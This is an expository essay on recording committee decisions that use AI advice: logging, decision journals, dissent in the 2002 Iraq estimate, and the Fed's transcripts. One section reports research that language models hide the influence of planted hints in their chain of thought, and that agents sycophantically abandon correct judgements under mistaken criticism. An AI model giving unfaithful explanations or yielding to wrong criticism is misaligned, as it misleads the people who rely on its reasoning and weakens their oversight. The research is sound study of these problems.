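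These experiments were all on individuals, but the panel is a group. *Timing of Algorithmic Advice*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, reports two laboratory experiments in which teams made predictions. Teams that received the algorithm's advice early performed better because they adopted it more readily, but they put less effort into working out the problem together. When the algorithm was poor, early advice made them perform worse.

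Judging a case before seeing the AI's advice helps protect against bad advice, but with a very accurate AI it may do more harm than good. An institution that wants only the most accurate answer should test both orders on its own cases. The argument for judging first is stronger for a decision record, because the first estimate is the only evidence of what people thought without the AI. The extra time can be small. Among clinicians who followed Everett and colleagues' instructions, judging first added about a minute and a half per case.

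### Logging the advice and the response

Yan's trial also shows how easily the origin of AI advice gets lost. GPT-4 drafted the recommendations in December 2025 and Yan then edited them, but nobody archived the exact prompt or the settings that control how much the model's answers vary, so the published study includes only a reconstruction of the instructions. A committee that relies on one employee's chat history can lose the same information.

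*AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (Alnasir, 2026), a review of research computing, sets the minimum record for a model-steered choice as the model version, its input, the rule or threshold applied to its output, and the resulting choice. The record may also need to include the model's uncertainty. For the panel, this means keeping the 0.20 threshold next to the 0.12. The clerk should also keep every run, not just the one shown to the panel. Everett and colleagues found that the same case could produce different diagnoses for different doctors, so a clerk who asks five times and keeps one answer may hide that the others ranged from 0.08 to 0.25.

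A complete log of the model's side of an exchange still doesn't show what people did with its answers. In *Human–AI Interactions as First-Class Data*, Taufer, Ng and colleagues (2026) describe two programmers who each consult an assistant a dozen times and leave nearly identical transcripts. One is fixing errors and testing each correction, while the other pastes in answers without trying anything. Someone who never consults the assistant may be working well alone or stuck. Taufer and colleagues therefore store seven things together for each exchange: the user's request and the state of the work behind it, the full prompt, the response, the user's assessment, the wider problem, details of the model, and details of the record, such as its timestamp.

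A committee needs a simpler version of the assessment. A log showing that the AI's report was on everyone's screen doesn't show whether all five members read it carefully or none did. The third step of the procedure helps fill this gap by requiring each member to respond in writing. The dissenter's entry might read: "AI 0.12, mine 0.60, unchanged. It relied on the pilot, where staff were experienced. Ours will be new." Members who agree with the AI should give a reason too, because agreeing is easier if the institution documents only overrides.

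The log should also preserve how the advice looked on screen. In *GRAPHIONALE*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) showed 204 people an AI's reasons either as text or as a diagram of arguments and objections. The diagram helped people judge when to trust the AI on verbal problems, although they found it more tiring and less satisfying. On visual problems, people liked the diagram more but judged less well when to trust the AI. A screenshot is enough to record which version the panel saw.

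### What the AI's explanation can support

Many models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It looks like the reasons that panel members write, so a clerk may want to note that the AI estimated 0.12 *because* the pilot went well. Researchers have tested whether chains of thought are faithful, meaning that they report what influenced the answer.

The usual test is to add a hint to a question. In the *CRoS* (2026) version, researchers choose questions that a model answers correctly, then add a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint almost certainly caused the change. A second AI then checks whether the model's written reasoning includes a statement that the hint influenced the answer. The score is the share of switched answers with such a statement.

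Scores on such tests have been low. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports that Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint and found that models disclosed using a hint in well under 20 per cent of cases. They concluded that reading a model's reasoning can reveal bad behaviour but cannot rule it out.

Planted hints are artificial, so other researchers have looked for the problem without them. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites work by Arcuschin and colleagues in which a model may answer yes to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?", with an argument for each. The paper's own experiments also found reasoning that left out important parts of a choice. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) looked for factors that changed a model's decisions on job, loan and university applications but never appeared in its reasoning, and detected some in the hiring task.

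Another weakness of numerical estimates is that the same reasons can accompany very different numbers. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) examined how much models trusted information from people of different backgrounds, and found essentially the same written justification for probabilities anywhere from 0.5 to 1.0. If that holds for the panel's adviser, it could give the same paragraph about the pilot's success with an estimate of 0.12 or 0.25, which fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

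The evidence is less bleak for hard problems. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research showing that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to reach the answer, as a person may need paper for a long multiplication. It also cites work in which models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tests whether errors inserted into the written steps affect what follows, and finds that the role of the reasoning depends on the difficulty of the task. But a reader can't easily tell from the finished text alone whether the model needed the reasoning to reach its answer.

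The record can therefore state the AI's estimate of 0.12 and the explanation it gave, but it should not present the explanation as the cause of the estimate. The clerk can still check the facts in the explanation, such as whether the pilot had the success rate the AI cited. To test how much the pilot influenced the estimate, the clerk can remove the pilot from the material and ask the AI again several times. If the estimates stay around 0.12, the pilot probably mattered less than the explanation suggested. The log should include these checks and their dates, because a test done after the vote could not have informed the vote.

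### Decision journals and premortems

The members' private notes amount to five entries in a shared decision journal, with the probabilities and reasons that Drucker's simple version left out. Members should also note what would change their minds. They can learn more from a bad outcome if they wrote "0.15 chance of failure by next December, mainly because the pilot met its targets" than if they wrote "I expect the programme to work", which fits almost any later account of what happened.

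*Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) tested a similar idea on AI agents. The idea comes from Annie Duke's book on decision-making, which advises people to write down what they believe, why and how firmly before they see the outcome. Bui had agents list their main claims, the evidence and their confidence before reading a user's criticism. In one test, mistaken criticism made five Gemini models abandon correct judgements of program code in 9 to 28 per cent of cases. With the list, they did so in at most 0.2 per cent. Writing the same list after reading the criticism gave very little of this benefit.

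The timing result fits the case for journals well, but it comes from software agents responding to criticism, and people learning from outcomes may behave differently. The strongest model did slightly worse with the list on a small set of professional reports, and Bui warns that writing a list too early can lock in an unfinished draft. A panel can reduce that risk by treating first estimates as provisional and inviting members to revise them.

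The best-known evidence on human forecasts comes from a tournament that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for world events and received scores. The winning team, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, found that brief training in probability, working in teams and grouping the best forecasters together all improved accuracy. But the untrained volunteers also wrote down probabilities, so these comparisons cannot show how much writing them down improved accuracy.

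Professional analysts' forecasts can also prove accurate when checked. In a 2014 study, David Mandel and Alan Barnes compared about 1,500 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports with what happened. The analysts distinguished well between events that would and wouldn't occur, and if anything their probabilities were too cautious. The study shows that an institution can check its written forecasts, but it doesn't show that writing them down made the analysts better at forecasting.

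None of this work compared people who kept a journal of real, one-off decisions with similar people who didn't, so it didn't test the effect of keeping one. Tournament forecasters also answered many questions and learned the results fairly quickly. A panel that approves three programmes a year may wait a decade for enough outcomes to show whether events it gives a 15 per cent chance happen about 15 per cent of the time. Until then, the journal's surest benefit is that it preserves the original forecast, so members can check it if they later remember 15 per cent as 40 per cent.

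Another weakness is that people asked to support a plan may not look hard for ways it could fail. A premortem, an exercise popularised by the psychologist Gary Klein, addresses this by having a group imagine that the plan has already failed and each person write down why. This makes it acceptable for doubters to speak, because finding problems is now the task and not a sign of disloyalty. In a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington, people wrote longer and more specific explanations for an event when told that it had definitely happened. Longer explanations are not necessarily more accurate, so this is only indirect support for premortems.

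The panel could hold its premortem after the clerk collects the second estimates and before the discussion. Two of the members who wrote 0.10 might then name inexperienced staff as a cause of failure, which neither had mentioned before. They should record the cause and any new estimate in a dated entry and leave the original 0.10 unchanged.

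## Recording disagreement so that later readers find it

The panel member who put the chance of failure at 0.60 has left a dated note with a reason. Where the panel keeps the note and how summary writers handle it will affect whether anyone reads it a year later. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies recorded several well-argued dissents about Iraq's weapons, but most people who relied on the agencies' conclusions never saw the dissents.

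### The dispute over the aluminium tubes

A National Intelligence Estimate is the US intelligence agencies' most authoritative joint assessment, and an agency that disagrees with part of it can add its own view in a footnote or text box. In September 2002, while Congress was debating whether to authorise war, senators asked for an estimate on Iraq. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), estimates typically take three to six months, but the agencies finished this one in about three weeks. The analysts had one all-day meeting to settle their differences, and nobody sent the draft to outside experts.

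The sharpest dispute was over 60,000 high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. In April 2001 the CIA reported that they had little use except in centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. A day later the Department of Energy, which employed the government's nuclear experts, replied that the tubes were more likely meant for a conventional weapon. Within a month its analysts had found that Iraq had long made 81-millimetre rockets from similar tubes, and had 66,737 of them in 1996. The CIA then reported that the tubes matched a published centrifuge design from the 1950s, although their walls were more than three times as thick as in any version of that design.

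By the time of the estimate, the four agencies that analysed intelligence from all sources were evenly split. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency thought the tubes were for centrifuges, while the Energy Department and the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) thought they were for rockets. Yet the estimate attributed the centrifuge view to "most agencies". The drafters reached that majority only by also counting two agencies that mainly collected intelligence, one from intercepted communications and the other from images.

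INR was also alone in rejecting the larger claim that Iraq was reviving its nuclear weapons programme. In its alternative view, included in the declassified *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002), INR wrote that Iraq's known activities did not "add up to a compelling case". It followed the "No, Y because" form that Carlin wanted from a dissent, giving reasons for thinking the tubes were for rockets. These included the very large number Iraq wanted, the way Iraqis had tested them and how little they did to keep the purchases secret.

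The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence later agreed with INR on both points. Its staff tried to ignore post-war discoveries until they had finished analysing the pre-war material. This offers some protection against hindsight bias, although they already knew that the invasion had turned up no stockpiles. The Energy Department was right only about the tubes. Its analysts wrote in *Iraq* (2002), a technical note from that September, that the tubes were probably for conventional weapons but that other signs indicated an intention to revive the nuclear programme.

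### How readers missed the doubts

The dispute never reached some readers. Between July 2001 and July 2002, the CIA produced at least nine more assessments that discussed the tubes. Most went only to senior policymakers, so analysts at other agencies could not challenge them. George Tenet, who led the CIA and oversaw the other agencies, testified that he first heard of the disagreement in mid-September 2002, almost a year and a half after it began.

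Even readers who had the estimate could miss a dissent. INR considered reports that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa "highly dubious" and said so in a text box meant for the section on the nuclear programme. Late in the drafting, staff moved the discussion of the tubes to an annex and split INR's box in two. They mistakenly put the uranium objection in the annex, on page 84, while the claim it disputed was on page 24. INR's analysts didn't notice the mistake when they edited their boxes a few days later.

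The estimate also opened with a summary, its "key judgments", which was less cautious than the main text. One key judgment was that Baghdad "has chemical and biological weapons". A CIA analyst told the committee that one of the caveats in the main text belonged in that sentence, and an INR analyst pointed out that many readers never get past the summary. John McLaughlin, the CIA's acting director, conceded in July 2004 that the key judgments lacked adequate qualification. *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004) reports that he also argued that anyone who read the whole document would find "ample material for serious debate". He was right about that, but the summary exists for busy officials, who may not have time to read more than eighty pages.

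Three days after the agencies approved the estimate, the CIA published an unclassified paper for Congress and the public. The Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004) compared the two texts and found that the public version removed "we judge" or "we assess" from five main findings and omitted both the dissenting agencies' names and the table of confidence levels.

| Subject | Classified estimate | Public paper |
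|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | "We judge Iraq has some lethal and incapacitating BW agents" | The same claim without "We judge" |
| Chemical stockpile | Probably 100 to 500 tonnes, but "we have little specific information" | Probably "a few hundred metric tons" |
| Aluminium tubes | The Energy Department disagrees; INR explains why in a separate box | "Some" specialists think they are for conventional weapons |
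| Drones | The Air Force's intelligence chief disagrees that their main purpose is to deliver chemical or biological weapons | "Most analysts" think they are probably for biological weapons |
| When Iraq would use its weapons | Low confidence | No confidence level |

The public could therefore learn that somebody disagreed about the tubes, but not that the doubters included the government's own nuclear experts. Who dissents can matter as much as how many people do. The Air Force likewise had the main responsibility for technical analysis of drones.

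The official in charge of the paper told the committee that he had removed "we" for style, because he didn't know whether the paper would name an author. But a 1998 government paper on the same subject used "we" only once and still conveyed doubt, with words such as "probably" and "apparently". His colleagues had a more serious reason for leaving out the agencies' names. If Iraq learned that an American agency believed the tubes were for rockets, it could use that as a cover story. But the public paper already mentioned conventional weapons as a possible use, so leaving out the names hid only the standing of those who believed that explanation.

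Deletions from the classified estimate may not account for every doubt missing from the public paper, because the CIA had started the paper separately. Prados, in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, points to a draft from July 2002, before senators had requested the estimate. Staff later added a declassified version of the estimate's key judgements. Senator Rockefeller, the committee's vice chairman, said that the changes "broke all in one direction", towards greater danger. Most did, but the Carnegie Endowment also found alarming claims that appeared only in the classified version, such as that Iraq had probably developed genetically engineered biological agents. Somebody also added to the public version that Iraq might use biological weapons against the American homeland. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*, neither Tenet nor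 the official who oversaw the estimate could say who had added it.

That December, CIA analysts reviewed the weapons declaration Iraq had submitted to the United Nations. Their paper, headed "U.S. Analysis", repeated the claims about tubes and uranium but again omitted the objections from INR and the Energy Department. An INR analyst complained that neither agency had seen the draft before it went to the White House. A second version, a week later, also omitted the objections.

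In each case the claim and the objection were separate pieces of text, so a writer could copy one without the other. Uncertainty gets lost in the same way when analysts build one judgement on another, which the committee called "layering". The estimate's claim that Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons rested largely on a judgement that it might have been moving them, which rested largely on sightings of a particular kind of tanker truck. If each of three such steps is 70 per cent likely when the one before it is true, the chance that all three are true is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent. A writer who copies only the last step, with its 70 per cent, makes the conclusion look about twice as likely as the full argument supports.

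Comparing two versions is not hard. The Parliament of Australia printed the declassified excerpts and highlighted everything the public paper had left out. Outsiders could not do this until the White House released the excerpts in July 2003, four months after the invasion, but someone inside the agencies could have done it before publication.

Even a perfect copy of the estimate would not have corrected its worst mistake, the judgement that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. No agency dissented from that judgement, and the confidence table listed it under high confidence. The committee found that the agencies had techniques for challenging their shared assumptions, such as appointing a devil's advocate, but did not use them.

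### What Directive 203 now requires

After this failure, ODNI set analytic standards in Intelligence Community Directive 203, first issued in 2007. The current version gives numerical ranges for terms such as "likely" (55 to 80 per cent) and "very likely" (80 to 95 per cent). Analysts must distinguish likelihood from confidence, which describes how good the evidence and reasoning are, and may not put both in the same sentence. For example, someone can be highly confident that a coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads.

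When analysts explain their uncertainty, they should say how much a judgement depends on an assumption and what new evidence would change it. When they discuss an alternative explanation, they should say how likely it is and describe the assumptions behind it. The duty to tell readers about significant differences of judgement expressly covers disputes between two agencies. An analyst who thinks a product breaks the standards can complain within the agency and then confidentially to an ombuds at ODNI.

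Under these rules, a public paper could not have turned "we judge that Iraq has" into "Iraq has", and it would have had to report the even split over the tubes. But the directive doesn't give dissenters the right to write the passage about their own view, or require that passage to appear next to the claim they dispute. Analysts apply the standards to suit each product's purpose, so the writer of a one-page summary has plenty of freedom. The directive also applies to intelligence agencies but not to the speechwriters and officials who quote them.

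McMahon (2024) points out in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* that the existing standards don't explicitly address the role of technology in analysis. McMahon wants an update under which a human analyst remains responsible for every assessment, and argues that an AI tool that offers an alternative explanation should also explain why it found that alternative less persuasive. This could make alternatives easier to include, but the record should distinguish a dissent from an alternative that nobody involved believes. Readers learn more from a nuclear engineer who rejects the centrifuge theory than from a model that lists rockets as the second of three possibilities because it was instructed to give three.

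### Dissent procedures elsewhere

Procedures at other institutions differ in who may file a dissent, who has to answer it, and whether it stays with the decision.

| Procedure | Who may file | Who must answer | Does it travel with the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissent in an intelligence estimate | A participating agency | Nobody | In the full text; often not in summaries |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission: non-concurrence | Staff involved with a draft document | The managers responsible for it | Yes, as the draft goes up for approval |
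| Nuclear Regulatory Commission: differing professional opinion | Any employee or contractor | A senior manager, after a three-person review | No, it has its own file |
| NASA: formal dissent | Any member of a team | The next level of management, with appeals up to the head of the agency | It joins the project's records |
| State Department: Dissent Channel | Department employees | The policy planning staff, normally within 30 to 60 working days | No |
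| US Supreme Court: dissenting opinion | Any justice who took part | Nobody, though majorities often reply | Yes, in the same publication |

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses America's nuclear power stations, has one procedure for objecting before a decision and another for objecting afterwards. An employee who objects to a draft can have the objection, and the managers' response, attached to it as it passes to more senior managers. To challenge an established position, an employee files a differing professional opinion, helps to choose one of the three reviewers, and can appeal against the result. The second procedure produces a much more thorough answer, but someone who later reads only the original decision may not know that the separate file exists.

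The night before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets advised against launching in the cold. Their managers overruled them, and a presidential commission later found that the NASA officials who made the final decision never knew of the engineers' objections. Under NASA's current rules, people can agree, disagree but support the decision, or formally dissent. In a formal dissent, the two sides write a joint account of the facts they agree on, their different positions and their recommendations, and send it to the next level of management. Separating "disagree but support" from "agree" also avoids the problem with the FDA's "alignment", which can make reluctant support look like agreement.

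The State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War. Employees use it to send objections to foreign policy directly to the department's leaders, who must reply. The policy papers don't have to mention those objections. In July 2021, 23 diplomats in Kabul used the channel to warn that the Afghan government could soon collapse, as it did the following month. When a congressional committee demanded their cable in 2023, the department first offered a briefing and a written summary. Committee members could read the cable itself only after the committee threatened further action.

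Judicial dissents are the recorded disagreements that later readers are most likely to find. Justice Kavanaugh's objection in the DACA case is part of the same published decision as the majority's answer, so anyone who looks up one will find the other. But the syllabus, an official digest printed at the front of each Supreme Court decision, lists the justices who dissented and normally leaves out their reasons. Some courts, including the EU's Court of Justice, publish no dissents, so their readers cannot tell a unanimous judgment from a narrow one.

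The best model for a committee that uses AI would combine the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's practice of attaching dissent to the draft, NASA's statement of agreed facts and the courts' practice of publishing both sides together. None of these procedures guarantees that later summaries will include the dissent.

### What a dissent can tell a later reader

Carrying dissents forward takes space and effort, so it matters whether they contain useful information. The best statistical evidence comes from central banks, whose committees vote often and in numbers. Members of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee each vote for an interest rate, and the bank publishes their votes. In a 2004 study, the economist Petra Gerlach-Kristen summarised each split with a measure called skew:

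skew = average rate members voted for − rate the committee chose

Suppose six members vote to keep the rate at 4 per cent and three vote for 4.25. The committee keeps it at 4, but the average vote is 4.083, so the skew is +0.083. Gerlach-Kristen found that skew helped to predict the next changes in the interest rate, even after she allowed for what financial markets already expected. Positive skew pointed towards a rise. The minority's votes therefore contained information that the decision alone did not.

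Roman Horváth, Kateřina Šmídková and Jan Zápal later ran similar tests on the central banks of Britain, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Sweden, and found that votes helped to predict policy in all five. They also simulated committees in which the chair had more or less influence. The votes were informative when members had uncertain evidence and voted fairly independently, but less informative when members deferred to the chair. This is another reason to collect members' estimates before anyone speaks.

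The studies show that a reader who wants to know where an institution is heading should look at its split votes, but they don't show that the minority usually has the better policy. Dissents may predict later decisions because the dissenters noticed a change in the economy before their colleagues did. But they also vote at the next meeting, and after a five-to-four split, only one member of the majority needs to switch for the dissenters to win.

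In August 2008, seven members of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee voted to keep the interest rate at 5 per cent, while Timothy Besley wanted 5.25 and David Blanchflower wanted 4.75. Within seven months the financial crisis had driven the rate down to 0.5 per cent, which makes Blanchflower look prescient and Besley mistaken. But inflation was well above its target that August, so Besley's vote was not unreasonable. The two dissents cancelled out, so the skew, which is the difference between the average vote and the rate chosen, was zero. A reader with only the average would have thought the committee was unanimous.

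Official votes also understate disagreement. Ellen Meade compared the votes of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee under Alan Greenspan with transcripts of its meetings. Members formally dissented about 7.5 per cent of the time but voiced disagreement in discussion about 30 per cent of the time. A record that lists only dissenting votes would miss most of the disagreement in such a committee.

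Dissenters are often wrong, and simple arithmetic explains why. Imagine five members who must choose between two answers that seem equally likely at first. Each member judges independently and is right 70 per cent of the time. If they split 4–1, the odds that the majority is right are

(0.7⁴ × 0.3) ÷ (0.3⁴ × 0.7) = (0.7 ÷ 0.3)³ ≈ 12.7 to 1

Suppose five members vote independently on a yes-or-no question, and each is right 70 per cent of the time. If they split four to one, the majority has about a 93 per cent chance of being right and the dissenter 7 per cent. But if the four members of the majority all took their answer from one AI adviser, which is also right 70 per cent of the time, their votes count as only one judgement, and the dissenter's chance of being right rises to 50 per cent.

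Some of the support for the view that Iraq's tubes were for centrifuges came from people who had heard mainly one side. The CIA hired outside contractors who supported its view, but they worked only from material the CIA gave them, talked to no other agency and finished in a day. An army intelligence analyst whose work appeared in the estimate as expert support had not read the Energy Department's papers, and knew of its position only from agencies that strongly disagreed with it. A reader who sees a 4–1 vote therefore needs to know what each side relied on before deciding how much attention the dissent deserves.

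### When recording dissent becomes a ritual

A committee can follow every rule about recording dissent and still ignore what the dissenters say. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for controlling the companies that build the most powerful AI systems, warns that an institution may log a genuine challenge only after the decision. Its records would then show that someone heard the dissent, but not that it could have changed anything. The paper links this problem to research on organisations that adopt a respectable procedure and then carry on as before.

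Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on the decision should challenge it beforehand, and that the record should state whether the decision-maker accepted, overrode or ignored the challenge. Decision-makers should answer warnings in writing. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want companies to publish how many decisions changed after a challenge, which they consider more revealing than how many were stopped.

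The timing rule is sound, and a committee can check it by comparing dates. The count is easier to manipulate. A committee that wants a better figure can start with a careless draft and let colleagues correct it, or record trivial objections and accept them. A committee that listens to doubters from the start may have few changes left to make. An auditor would learn more by picking ten dissents at random and checking who read each one, when they read it, and whether they could still have chosen differently. The proposal draws mainly on comparisons with fields such as banking and aviation, and its proponents acknowledge that the theories they cite don't prove it would work.

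A dissent can be valuable even if it fails to change the decision. INR's alternative view did not stop anyone from believing the centrifuge theory in 2002, but it allowed the Senate's investigators to see, two years later, that the agencies had the evidence for a better judgement at the time and that some of their own experts had made it. Without the dissent, the agencies could more easily have argued that nobody could have known.

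### The parts of a useful dissent

A dissent can help both the people making a decision and later reviewers if it has four parts and a rule for copying it. The example is again the panel that approved a programme by 4 votes to 1.

| Part | What to write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What the dissenter disputes, with a number where possible | "The chance of failure is 0.60, so we should refuse." |
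| Evidence | The facts behind the claim and where to find them | "The pilot sites had experienced staff. The new sites don't; see the staffing plan, page 6." |
| What would change the dissenter's mind | Something the institution could observe | "If two new sites meet the pilot's targets within three months, I would go below 0.20." |
| Reply | The majority's answer, written before the vote | "We expect four weeks of training to close most of the gap." |
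| Copying rule | The shortest version that every summary must include | "Approved 4–1. One member put the risk of failure at 60%, because new sites lack experienced staff." |

People most often leave out the third part, which makes the dissent useful before the final outcome is known. The panel can try two sites first, or at least check on them after three months. Asking for the third part also puts some pressure on the dissenter, since someone who can't name any evidence that would change their mind may be expressing a general dislike of the programme. The reply shows whether the majority understood the objection, and here it also gives reviewers a second thing to check, which is whether four weeks of training was enough.

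The copying rule addresses what went wrong in 2002. The short version of the dissent should be in the same paragraph as the decision, not in a box, footnote or annex that a writer or an AI summariser can leave out. It should include the reason as well as the vote. The dissenter should approve the wording and see each new summary before it goes out. That would have given INR and the Energy Department a chance to object to the first December paper before it reached the White House. But INR's analysts had the rearranged estimate and still didn't notice that their objection was misplaced, so someone should check specifically that the dissent is beside the decision. Anyone who shortens the dissent further should sign and date a note explaining why. If even one line would reveal a secret, the summary can still state that a dissent exists, how many people joined it and which file contains it.

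## Choosing who may read the record, and when

The panel member who put the chance of failure at 0.60 might have written 0.30 if the programme's director were going to read the note the next morning. Outsiders can check a decision more easily if they can read the record, but people who expect readers may say less, or say it somewhere else. An institution therefore needs to settle who may read each part of a record, and when, before anyone writes it. The best evidence on how much the prospect of readers changes what people say comes from the US central bank, the Federal Reserve, whose policymakers suddenly learned that their private discussions would become public.

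### The Federal Reserve's forgotten transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee sets American interest rates. Seven governors and the presidents of 12 regional banks join its discussions, but only 12 of the 19 vote at any one meeting. From the 1970s, staff taped the meetings to help them write the minutes, and members believed that only the minutes survived. Staff did record over the tapes, but they first typed a nearly verbatim transcript and kept a copy in the archives.

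Most members learned this in October 1993, while Congress was pressing the Fed to be more open. Alan Greenspan, the chairman, had warned that if half-formed ideas became public, the record would turn into "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". The Fed still agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay, and soon extended the policy to new ones.

Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they thought their words were private with what they said when they expected their words to be published. Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, first made this comparison, using 72 meetings from 1989 to 1997. Their data came from Meade, who read the transcripts and recorded whether each member agreed with Greenspan's proposed interest rate or wanted a higher or lower one. Members voiced less disagreement once they expected publication.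 Meade and Stasavage's 2004 working paper reported the same effect for the committee's "bias", its signal about where rates might go next.

*Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006) counts the voting members' disagreements in Meade's data for 32 meetings on each side of 1993.

| | 1989–92 | 1994–97 |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions on record | 325 | 320 |
| Voiced disagreement with the chair | 48 (15%) | 27 (8%) |
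| – by governors | 17 | 5 |
| – by regional presidents | 31 | 22 |
| Formal dissenting votes | 35 | 13 |

Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, later corrected the estimate that members voiced disagreement about 30 per cent of the time. The revised figures are 11.8 per cent for voters and 19.3 per cent for non-voters, or about 15 per cent overall. The overall figure is still about twice the rate of formal dissent.

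A simple before-and-after comparison is weak because other things changed too. The later decisions may have been easier, though Swank and colleagues doubt it because the committee changed rates ten times in the later period and five times in the earlier one. Greenspan's growing reputation could also have made his colleagues less inclined to argue.

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, dealt with this problem by comparing members with one another. Newcomers have more to prove than veterans, so if publication affects people through their careers, it should change newcomers' behaviour more. Anything that affected everyone equally, such as a recession, cancels out:

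effect = change among newcomers − change among veterans

They followed the 19 members serving in late 1993, covering the four years before and the four years after. They counted words, statements, questions and numbers, and used software that groups words into topics to measure what each member talked about. They also separated the two main parts of a meeting. In the first, members give prepared views on the economy and the chair says little. In the second, the chair proposes a policy and the others respond.

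| | Economic outlook | Policy debate |
|---|---|---|
| All members: statements | No clear change | −16% |
| All members: questions | No clear change | −29% |
| All members: numbers cited | +53% | +45% |
| Newcomers' extra change: statements | No clear change | −34% |
| Newcomers' extra change: questions | No clear change | −52% |
| Newcomers' extra change: numbers cited | +48% | +78% |

The last three rows compare a newcomer with a colleague who had 20 more years at the Fed, as a percentage of the average before the change. In the first part of the meeting, newcomers brought more data and raised a wider range of topics, which suggests they had prepared harder. In the second part, they spoke up less often, asked fewer questions and kept to a narrower range of topics. When Hansen and colleagues repeated the analysis as if the change had happened in 1990, they found almost none of these effects,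 so the differences probably didn't come from an older trend.

There is weaker evidence that newcomers also became less willing to disagree with Greenspan. Their choice of topics made agreement look 3.5 per cent more likely, but this result was not statistically significant when the software used 70 topics instead of 40, or when Hansen and colleagues used Meade and Stasavage's hand-coded disagreements.

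Hansen and colleagues measured how far other members later took up topics that newcomers raised, to find out whether the gain from preparation outweighed the loss from caution. By this measure, newcomers' influence on Greenspan at the next meeting rose by 2 to 12 per cent, depending on the formula. Hansen and colleagues concluded that the benefit was at least as large as the harm. However, members can take up a topic without making a better decision, and a cautious newcomer may choose topics that others were already about to discuss.

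Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, tried to estimate publication's effect on the quality of advice directly. Across 347 meetings from 1970 to 2008, they found that publication reduced governors' disagreement with the chair by about ten percentage points, from 29 per cent, and presidents' by about four. Yet their model implies that members became more likely overall to recommend the right policy, because they set aside personal leanings towards high or low rates to look competent and impartial. Recommendations improved in recessions and got worse in booms. The estimate depends on the model's assumptions, including that either tighter or looser policy was the right answer at each meeting.

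If these estimates are right, an institution can make better decisions under scrutiny while leaving a record that shows less of its members' doubt. An overseer may gladly accept that tradeoff, but someone who wants to learn from the record will have less to learn from. The results also suggest treating prepared reasons differently from open debate, since the clearest gains came in the part of the meeting members had prepared for. Preparation may not explain the difference, though, because in the policy debate members were also responding to a chair who had spoken first.

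### Moving the argument elsewhere

Greenspan also predicted that publication would push members to talk privately beforehand and use the meeting to announce positions they had already agreed on. Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, described such talks. At first Greenspan visited governors individually before a meeting. Later he shared his views at a Monday gathering of the governors, which the regional presidents did not attend. Meyer found more give-and-take there than in the official meeting the next day.

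If members moved their arguments to these talks, disagreement in the official meeting should have fallen most among governors, and it did. Governors voiced 71 per cent fewer disagreements, and presidents 29 per cent fewer. The pattern lasted much longer in formal votes. Calomiris (2020) reports that presidents cast 72 of the 76 dissenting votes between 1994 and 2013, although governors had cast nearly half of all dissents since 1957.

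But Meyer arrived after the change, so his account can't show whether private talks became more common because of it. Hansen and colleagues also found that their main results grew stronger when they left out all the governors except Greenspan. Private talks in Washington therefore can't explain why inexperienced presidents became quieter.

For a committee that wants an honest record, private talks are worse than short minutes. Even a complete and accurate transcript of a rehearsed meeting can leave out the real reasons for a decision. The chair can reduce this risk by asking members to note any earlier discussion that changed their view, just as they note the effect of the AI's advice.

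### When people adapt to the record

The Fed's members could only change what they said, but employees who enter data or write up their own work can also change what the record shows about it. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) uses its title term for what happens when an organisation reshapes its work to make it recordable and people then adapt to the recording. Its example is "coffee badging", in which employees whose badges record office attendance tap in briefly and then leave. Amazon responded by counting only visits of at least two hours.

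Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 people who worked with algorithmic systems, such as software for hiring, purchasing or logistics. Of these, 58 said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of the 58 called the changes positive. One reported that co-workers "became more serious about the need for documenting what is relevant". But 22 said employees had changed their behaviour, and 23 said employees had tried to resist or evade the record-keeping. Some respondents may have reported both.

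The paper also lists ways people may appear to comply while undermining the record. They might adjust the timing of entries, put events in favourable categories, leave things out or falsify records. The survey didn't measure how often these happened. In the most specific report, one respondent described people making "mass changes" to information to meet their performance targets, then reversing them after the audit.

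The respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They described their own workplaces, nobody checked their accounts, and most had no more than five years' experience. Even in a random sample of 100, a result of 23 would be compatible with a true figure of about 16 to 32 per cent, and this sample wasn't random. The survey is good evidence that evasion happens, but not of how common it is, and it provides little evidence about senior committees.

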